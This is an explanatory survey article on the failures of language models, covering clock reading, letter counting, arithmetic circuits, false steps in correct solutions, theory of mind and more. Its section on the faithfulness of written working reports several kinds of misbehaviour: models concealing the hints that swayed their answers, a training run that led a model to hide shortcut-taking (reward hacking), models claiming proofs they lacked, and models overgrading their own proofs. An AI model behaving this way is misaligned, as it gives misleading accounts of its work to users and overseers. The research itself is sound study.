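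People scored lower than the word "easy" suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, typically in about a minute. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single attempt, though their scores also cover the variants. The 90.8% figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the questions that people found hardest. Before that, people got 80.3% right. Nearly all their errors were their own mistakes rather than the result of faulty questions. For instance, when one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

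No person answered the variants, and no person answered the same question more than once, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 92.4% or 63.0%. If people's errors were independent, a person with a 90.8% success rate would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. This estimate is very rough, because careful people would do better than careless ones and everyone would get tired. But the study provides no evidence that an unaided person is more reliable on these questions than the best models.

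In the study, people and models found different kinds of question hard. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76%. The models' single-attempt scores on the final original questions were highest on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 98%, and lowest on vision, at 83%. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite orders. Models almost always got logical deduction questions right, although these were the hardest kind for people.

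Even within the final exam, the questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than those that only three solved. The models scored 89% on the first group and 93% on the second. How obvious a question seems to a user is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

One of Google's image generators made most of the pictures, and generated pictures can contain odd details. But people did well on the vision questions, so the pictures must have been legible. Google's models don't seem to have had an advantage, since other companies' models got the highest scores on the picture families.

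The ban on tools matters more. Sorting a list or reversing a string is trivial for a model that can run code, so many of the text failures might disappear in a product that allows it. Tools may help less with vision. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, August (2026) gave photographs of puzzle pieces to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and to Claude models. They could process the images with code, and they proposed sensible methods, such as tracing each edge as a curve and looking for its mirror image. But they misjudged where the corners and sockets were and kept suggesting pairs that could not fit. Codex solved a 36-piece puzzle when the pieces were clean digital images in the right orientation. August's informal experiment took place in July 2026 with models that have since been replaced, and August invited readers to show that a better method would work.

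### Reading a clock

Clock reading is the best-known visual failure, though models have improved quickly. ClockBench tests it with 180 clock designs. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model has to say whether each clock shows a valid time and, if so, read it. Further questions involve adding or subtracting time, turning a hand or converting to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported a top score of 13.3% in the first results. By March 2026 the top score was about 50%, still far below the human score. Stanford HAI reports that when people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

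Misreading a clock by hours suggests that a model has confused the hour and minute hands. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model mistook the hour hand for the minute hand, it also judged less accurately where the hands were pointing.

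Newer models still vary widely at reading clocks. In *time-wizard*, the developer jadidbourbaki tested three of them on 200 photographs at maximum reasoning effort and counted an answer as correct if it was within one minute. GPT-5.6 Sol got 61.5% right, Claude Fable 5.1 21.5% and Claude Opus 5 15.5%. Claude Opus 5's average error was 141 minutes, not much better than the 180 expected from random guesses. It read a sharp photograph of a tower clock showing 3:28 as 4:28.

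jadidbourbaki also trained a very small model, with 450 million adjustable numbers, on 2,796 labelled photographs. Training took 142 seconds and cost about 15 cents. The small model then got 59.0% right without any written working, which is level with GPT-5.6 Sol within the margin of error. The training adjusted the vision encoder as well as the language model, so that the encoder could learn to pass on the angle of each hand. This supports the idea that the large models lack visual detail and not reasoning, though it doesn't prove it, since the training changed both parts at once. The test has no human baseline, and some of its photographs are too small or blurred for anyone to read to the minute. A perfect score is therefore impossible, and 61.5% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

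Models also read clocks better at common times than at unusual ones. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It uses GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock reader to check whether an image generator draws clocks at the requested time. For times on the quarter hour, GPT-5.6 found both hands in the right place in 71.8% of drawings, Claude Opus 5 in 63.1% and the specialised reader in 77.7%. For other times, the figures for the two general models fell to 50.7% and 46.7%, but the specialised reader's stayed at 77.6%. Its figure should have dropped too if the generator had drawn the unusual times badly, so it is more likely that the general models misread them.

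Training data could cause this bias. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models answered 10:10 whatever time the clock showed. When the same models read other instruments, their answers clustered at multiples of ten, and extra reasoning did not remove the effect.

The most recent evidence is more favourable. In October 2026, *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to read clocks in generated pictures without telling them the intended times. The two models' readings of the hands put 96.0% of the clock faces in the same category, such as "correct", "10:10" or "hands swapped". In a second round, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Opus, the agreement was 97.3%.

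Two models could often agree without reading the clocks accurately if both habitually answered 10:10, especially as many of the clocks did show 10:10. But a shared habit can't explain the whole result, because when Cazzaniga gave the image generators a drawing of the correct dials to copy, the readings matched all three requested times (2:35, 6:50 and 11:20) in 75% of the pictures. This was still a much easier test than reading a blurred station clock to the minute, because the clocks were large and clear and a minute hand counted as correct if it was within five minutes of the target.

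## Why can fluent text outrun precise reasoning?

Most of the failures in Humanity's First Exam involved pictures, but models also got text questions wrong, especially when they showed little of their working. These wrong answers can read as well as correct ones. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could explain why a model writes fluently but counts, decodes or calculates badly, and more than one may contribute to the same mistake. Most of the experiments behind these proposals used models from 2023 to 2025, so some of the weaknesses have since shrunk.

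### Grammar is easier to learn than reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, using the language to do things in the world. Someone who says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs formal competence to make the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer noun, "bedroom". Working out whether the doorbell will wake the dogs takes knowledge and reasoning unrelated to grammar.

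In people, language and reasoning depend on different parts of the brain. Scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that it is a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. We make this inference because other people's sentences usually reflect what they know and how they reason.

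Language models learned to write fluently and to reason precisely at different rates. GPT-2, from 2019, already wrote grammatical sentences, though many made little sense. A later model, trained on roughly as much text as a child hears, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. GPT-3, trained on far more text, could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit ones. One likely reason is that almost every sentence in the training text gives practice in grammar, while very few depend on the result of a calculation.

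Mahowald and colleagues expected reasoning to need more than next-word prediction, though they did not argue that it was out of reach. This expectation has held up well, since much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from training on answers that a program can check. They also suggested that models would benefit from separate components for language and reasoning, as in the brain, but this is less clear. GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly perfect on the exam's mathematical and algorithmic families without running any code, so one network can evidently handle both language and reasoning, though it might have developed specialised parts during training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for such a division inside models, and argues that if there is none, new architectures or training methods may be needed.

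### Likely answers are easier than unlikely ones

A model that learned by predicting text may do better when the correct answer is likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". To decode a message, you move every letter back by the same number of places, whether or not the result is a sensible sentence. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

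Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model decodes imprecisely, so that the right sentence fits only ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common, the model will give it ten times the probability of the right one. If the model decoded exactly, every wrong sentence would have a fit of zero, and how common it was would not matter. The bias toward common text therefore causes the most errors where the underlying calculation is imprecise.

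GPT-4 was also better at common tasks than at rare ones of the same difficulty. Internet text contains over a hundred times more ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence came with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which is how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It counted a string of 30 letters correctly and also gave 30 for a string of 29. (Round numbers are more common in text.)

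*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to write out its working. o1 did much better on rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes sorting harder, o1 was worse at sorting the words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

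Writing out the steps does not remove the bias toward probable text, because a model produces the steps by predicting text too. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found the same probability effects in models that decoded ciphers step by step.

o1 is now two years old, and the strongest models make few mistakes on text tasks like these. Some of the remaining ones still fit the pattern, such as answers to a more familiar version of a question in Humanity's First Exam. Code avoids the bias, since a program that shifts letters has no preference for sensible sentences, but the model still has to write the program for the shift in the question and not for the usual one.

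### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that models process tokens, not letters. If the software splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", the model receives three identifiers, and nothing in the identifier for "berry" shows that it contains two r's. The model can learn this only from other text, such as lists of spellings.

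Tokens don't make the task impossible, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store each token's letter counts and add them up. Experimental results conflict on whether models do something like this.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of four to ten letters. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 63% of the time. Correct counts had an average correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens in a word, compared with −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred, so models mainly had trouble with words that repeat a letter. On questions about position, models did worse when the letter was inside a long token.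 Tokenization therefore seems to obscure the order of letters more than their number.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) fed words to models one character at a time, which did not help them count and sometimes made them worse at it. This result does not rule out tokenization as the cause, because the models were trained on ordinary tokens and words split into single letters were unusual input for them.

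The most recent results come from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models much smaller than the leading ones. When the models had to count all the characters in an English word without writing out their working, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. When they wrote out their working, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, so these results alone don't show that the tokens cause the errors.

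Comparing English words with random strings of the same length is more informative. Tokenizers cut random letters into shorter pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so a random string has more tokens than a word of the same length. If the number of tokens were the obstacle, random strings should be harder. Larni and colleagues made 197 such comparisons across several models and tasks and found a significant difference in 25, with random strings easier in 23 of those. This suggests that long tokens cause more trouble than a large number of tokens, which agrees with the CharBench results on position, though most comparisons showed no clear difference.

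Newer models correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but that isn't good evidence that they can count letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots as evidence that developers trained recent models on this question. In November 2025, leading chatbots could still get it wrong after small changes, such as an extra r or a made-up word. These examples came from a handful of deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

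Written reasoning is a more general solution, because a model can spell out a word with one letter per token and then count the letters. But it can also lower accuracy. Given four worked examples, the open model Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome 95.2% of the time without written reasoning and 88.6% with it. The drop came mostly from rejecting more genuine palindromes. The hardest task in SyntaxBench was to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, although a single line of code does this perfectly.

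### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four open language models do arithmetic using something between a general procedure, such as adding in columns and carrying the one, and memorised sums. To find which parts of the network mattered, they replaced internal values from one calculation with values from another and watched how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers.

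Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron that is active for "226 − 68 =" responds to any subtraction whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to different features, such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but many rules each make 158 slightly more probable, and together they make it the most probable token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

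To check that the rules produce the answers, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other problems. They also compared problems the model got right with those it got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined push towards the correct answer was weaker.

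In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reports a related mechanism in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper uses a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which replaces parts of a network with components that are easier to interpret and traces how they affect one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another found the last digit, using a stored association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This process doesn't carry a one, but when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

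If a model works like this, it should sometimes get the last digit right but other digits wrong. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found many such errors when models multiplied without writing out the steps. For example, GPT-5.2 gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato also tested seven Qwen2.5 models on every product up to 99 × 99. The answer was off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, in 58% of the smallest model's errors and 90% of the largest model's.

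Sato takes this pattern as evidence that larger models have learned something like long multiplication and occasionally make mistakes in the steps. It does count against simple memorisation. So does his finding that the correlation between how often a problem appears in a large collection of web text and whether the model solves it fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. But a model that worked out the last digit exactly and estimated the answer's size poorly would also be wrong by multiples of ten, so we can't tell from this pattern whether a model follows one procedure or many partial rules.

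Partial rules may also result from how models tokenize numbers. Llama3-8B takes any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method uses. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might learn differently.

A model can avoid the problem by writing out the steps or using a calculator. Models have also improved at arithmetic, so the original advantage of passing sums to a Python program probably matters less now, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). Sato adds that a model with a calculator may not use it for small numbers, and so may still make mistakes.

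### A fixed amount of computation per token

A standard language model passes every token through the same layers, whether the next token is "the" or the product of two large numbers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model can't finish it before it has to produce a token. Writing out the intermediate steps gets around this limit, because the model runs through its layers again for each new token.

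A simple example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. For 11000, a person can start at "even", switch to "odd" at the first 1, switch back to "even" at the second, and ignore the zeros. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that any step-by-step procedure needs at least one step per bit, because it has to look at every bit. A model that writes down the running result only has to do one easy step at a time, however long the string is. Without writing down intermediate results, it has to process the whole string inside the network. It can work on many bits in parallel, though, so the number of layers doesn't directly determine the longest string it can handle.

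Sato let GPT-5.2 write only the answer and measured what he calls its "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model solves every possible problem.

| Task | Horizon | First failure found | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, by larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity, by number of bits | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced brackets, by number of characters | 10 | A string of 11 brackets | Not balanced | Balanced |
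| Fewest colours for a network, by number of points | 4 | Five points and four links | 2 | 3 |

In the last task, linked points must have different colours. The bracket question has a shortcut, because an odd number of brackets cannot balance.

The horizon is a strict measure because a single mistake ends it. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications up to 126 × 126 before it failed, and a horizon of four for parity doesn't mean that it gets most five-bit strings wrong. The results show what GPT-5.2 had learned to do without written working, which may be much less than its layers would allow. The failures don't show that the network ran out of computation, since a model of this size could memorise the parity of all 32 five-bit strings.

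Reasoning effort addresses this mechanism more directly than the other four, which fits GPT-6.2 Astra's large gains from a little reasoning in Humanity's First Exam. But in January 2026, Sato found that the older GPT-5.2 often called an unbalanced string of brackets balanced, even in its thinking mode. Tokenization may have contributed, because tokenizers often merge a run of brackets into one token.

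### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

A model that can solve a school word problem should also be able to solve it with different names and numbers. In 2024, researchers at Apple tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of problems from a popular benchmark. They also added an irrelevant statement to some versions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count, but a solver that uses every number might subtract five and answer 185. Several models did much worse with such additions, and critics often cite the study as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

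*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* used GSM-Symbolic in 2026 to compare models that reason in words with models that write a program. PAL, the program-writing method it tested, was the least robust to new names and numbers. The likely reason is that running a program can fix faulty arithmetic but not a misreading of the problem, whereas a model reasoning in words may still correct the misreading as it works.

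Other recent tests found much less sensitivity to superficial changes. In a pilot with 30 logic problems, *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced the symbols with invented names such as "Blorp" and "Wump". GPT-5.2's correct answers rose from 20 to 22, and Gemini 3's fell from 12 to 10. Differences this small could easily be chance, but a model that relied on familiar symbols should have done far worse.

TheoPhysEval provides stronger evidence about the best models, because many of its problems are published calculations with changed conditions. To do as well as it did, GPT-6 Astra must have adapted methods to those conditions, which is harder than coping with a new name or number. But neither test measured the effect of adding irrelevant statements, so they don't show how well current models would handle one like the remark about Oliver's small kiwis.

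### Missing understanding or slips in execution?

Mitchell regards the remaining errors as signs that models lack a human kind of understanding. She argues that models fail in bizarre and unpredictable ways, so whatever internal models of the world they have "are not like ours". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning went further in 2022, writing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said things that support both sides. He said in 2023 that a network learns a model of the world by predicting text, but in late 2025 he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

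The other reading is that models do reason but sometimes slip, like a person who knows how to multiply but forgets to carry a digit. Sato interprets GPT-5.2's errors this way, and Kelly and colleagues take a similar view of the failures in their exam. *Failure by Interference* (2025) offers a possible explanation from older, smaller models that had to close the right number of brackets. It found that the models contained both sound and faulty mechanisms for the task, and made errors when the faulty ones had more influence. GPT-2 XL always succeeded with one or two brackets and always failed with three. Calling that a slip is a stretch, since slips should happen only some of the time.

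Repeating a question is one way to tell random slips from gaps in understanding, since random slips should not keep recurring. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in the exam do recur when a question is repeated, but usually not on close variants of it, so they don't clearly fit either explanation. Misread pictures make the errors harder to interpret, because someone can misread a picture and still understand counting.

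Researchers can also test whether errors are slips or come from relying on familiar patterns by looking at which problems a model finds hard. Slips should become more common as a calculation needs more steps, however familiar it is, while a model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse on unfamiliar problems even when they need no more steps. Sato's results point towards slips, because the larger Qwen models depended less on how common a problem was and lost relatively more accuracy when it involved carrying. The cipher results for o1 point towards reliance on familiar patterns. A fair test on a current model would use problems hard enough that it still makes mistakes, keep the number of steps the same, and vary only how familiar the problems are.

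Giving the model a code interpreter would help with word problems and help researchers find the source of its errors. If it writes a correct program after getting the answer wrong without the interpreter, it understood the problem and only miscalculated. If the program wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis, the error was not in the arithmetic. Researchers could then change the wording to see whether the model overlooked a detail or consistently misunderstood the question.

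The two sides also mean different things by "understanding", so such tests would settle only part of the dispute. Mitchell points out that people, unlike language models, have bodies, explore the world out of curiosity and care about the consequences of what they do. If understanding requires those things, a model that made no errors could still lack it. But GPT-6 Astra's physics results are already good evidence that it understands physics, if understanding means being able to apply an idea correctly in unfamiliar cases.

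## Does a correct answer mean the reasoning was correct?

Chandra and colleagues graded only GPT-6 Astra's final answers to physics questions, not its working. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on hard physics questions. About 16% of the correct answers came with a false statement in the working, but only two of the 154 depended on one.

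### False steps in correct solutions

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions. Yeadon and colleagues kept physics questions that use only text, need several steps and have one exact answer, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions once, in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

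For each solution, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. Abandoning a proposed approach or leaving out a derivation did not count as an error, but a wrong equation did, even if the model later corrected it. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated and labelled all 237. Yeadon then settled the disagreements without seeing which labels came from people.

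| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

The zero is unsurprising, since a solution in which every step is true can hardly end with a false answer. Of the 24 correct answers with a false step, eight had the error in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired. Seven more had errors in side remarks that went beyond the question, and another seven had calculation errors that didn't change the result. In one of these, the same wrong factor entered the calculation twice and cancelled out.

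In the last two, the model had no valid argument for its answer. Part of one question asked whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, and amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

On these questions, a correct answer was strong evidence that the model's argument was essentially sound. It would be weaker evidence on a multiple-choice test with four options, where a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time.

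The count of 24 is approximate. In 79% of cases, the physicists and the AI debate agreed on whether a solution contained an error, but when both found one, they identified the same step only 51% of the time. The labellers also had the reference answers, so they may have overlooked mistakes in solutions that matched those answers.

Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The researchers corrected these answers for the study. With the original answers, a physicist who answered every question correctly would have scored only about 84%, and a model could have gained marks by repeating a mistake.

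### Asking another model to check

Someone who can't follow the physics might ask a second model to check the steps. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with eight models. The best, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the solutions that contained a false step and only 4% of the sound ones. By these figures, about 81% of the solutions it passed were sound, compared with 55% of the whole set, so a pass was useful but far from conclusive evidence. On average, the eight models identified the first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

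When the checkers also received the correct answer, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers, but they got no better at finding false steps in solutions with correct ones. They seem to have been mostly comparing answers.

To test this, the researchers gave seven of the checkers the same faulty solutions again, but told them that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the checkers had the true answer. In 177 cases, a checker had already pinpointed the first false step without a reference answer, but it passed 98 of those solutions when given the wrong one. When the researchers gave the checkers sound solutions with a wrong reference answer, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new complaints were about a nonexistent error in the middle of the working.

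Claude Fable 5 was as easy to mislead as most of the weaker models. A user who wants a second model to check an argument should therefore not tell it the expected answer.

### Does the working show how the model got its answer?

Even if every step a model writes is correct, the steps may not describe how it reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of one sum described carrying the one, but the model had computed the answer another way.

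That explanation came after the answer. Working that a model writes before its answer could be more informative, because the model can use it to produce the answer. Researchers call such working faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, clues in the question's metadata and information obtained unethically. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful working should have mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful working was longer on average than the faithful working, so longer working is not a sign of faithfulness.

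Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found large differences between them. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 39.7% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final replies, so someone who reads only the reply would miss most of them. The figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

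*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option it would have passed over, and the argument it then writes might decide the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling the models dishonest, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

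Training can also make a model less open in its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high mark without doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

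In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Some of a model's reasoning may never appear in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report, published before the release of OpenAI's Astra, that the model would use a technique called recurrent depth to reason outside the usual sequence of steps. If the report is right, Astra's written steps are a less complete record of its reasoning than those of earlier models.

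### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Teachers often ask students to explain a concept, because a student who explains it well can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models. They asked seven models, the newest from early 2025, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

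The models did much worse when they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example, and equally often when editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When judging whether a given example fit, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper doubles the 27% figure, so that guessing scores 100%.) GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

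Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question whether exams written for people can measure a model's understanding. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions can therefore be enough to test a person, because anyone who answers them all correctly has the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers those questions correctly but its interpretation is wrong for other examples. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

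One objection is that a single definition is too easy a test. The researchers therefore required several correct applications as well before they credited a model with passing S, and this made its later answers only modestly better. Their reply to the objection that people might fail the tasks too is weaker. They give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not have people do the same tasks. Under the strict definition, a single slip is enough for f to differ from f*, and people who can define a sonnet also write lines that don't scan. Without a human failure rate, we can't tell how unusual the models' 40% is. Some of the psychology labels are also debatable, because they rest on experts' judgements of posts from an online forum.

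The researchers also asked models to produce an example and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether the example was valid. After correcting for the same doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 2%, and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. The last two models are trained to write out their working, which may have helped, although some models without this training were also fairly consistent. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks.

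GPT-6 Astra's success in adapting published physics calculations to new conditions suggests that the gap between explaining a concept and applying it has narrowed a great deal, at least in physics. It is little evidence of whether the gap has narrowed for sonnets or psychological biases.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Grading a mathematical proof means checking its reasoning. A computer can do this for proofs written in Lean, but most mathematicians write theirs in ordinary language. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experienced olympiad competitors graded four attempts at each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models got less than 5% of the points, even though leading models already rivalled top students in contests that mark only the final answer.

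The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They assumed that patterns in small cases would continue, or called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single final answer in a box.

Models' proofs have improved a lot since then. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof received full marks if the argument was complete and none if an essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both agent harnesses tested. The other four models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

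Models graded these proofs, and three former olympiad medallists reviewed the grading. Human review matters because models can be generous graders. In the 2025 study, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. Nvidia's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), officially entered the 2026 contest and submitted six proofs that its own panel of model graders had passed. The official graders gave four of them full marks and the other two one point each. Its total of 30 points earned a gold medal, one point above the cutoff.

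Some models have also become less likely to claim a proof they don't have. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asked models to try to prove statements that recent research had shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader doesn't need to follow the mathematics. On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model tested, sometimes did.

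### What a convincing explanation is worth

How much a reader can infer from an explanation depends mainly on whether they can check it. A valid proof is valid however the model found it, so a reader who can verify every step doesn't need to trust the model. For a reader who can't, detailed working is only weak evidence that the answer is right. All 237 physics solutions had numbered steps, and 35% of them ended in a wrong answer.

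A model's explanation is also weak evidence of what influenced its answer. A user who worries that a model is just agreeing with them can start a new conversation and ask again without giving their opinion, preferably more than once because answers vary even when the prompt is the same. To check whether a model can apply a concept it has explained well, they can give it a case whose answer they already know.

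## Can models work out what other people believe?

Someone who asks for directions to a shop may not know that the shop has closed, and a useful answer depends on noticing this. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel, and to predict their behaviour from it. Good language models now pass nearly all the classic tests of this ability, though researchers disagree about what passing these tests shows. Models have done worse when the answer depends on what someone can see.

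### False beliefs

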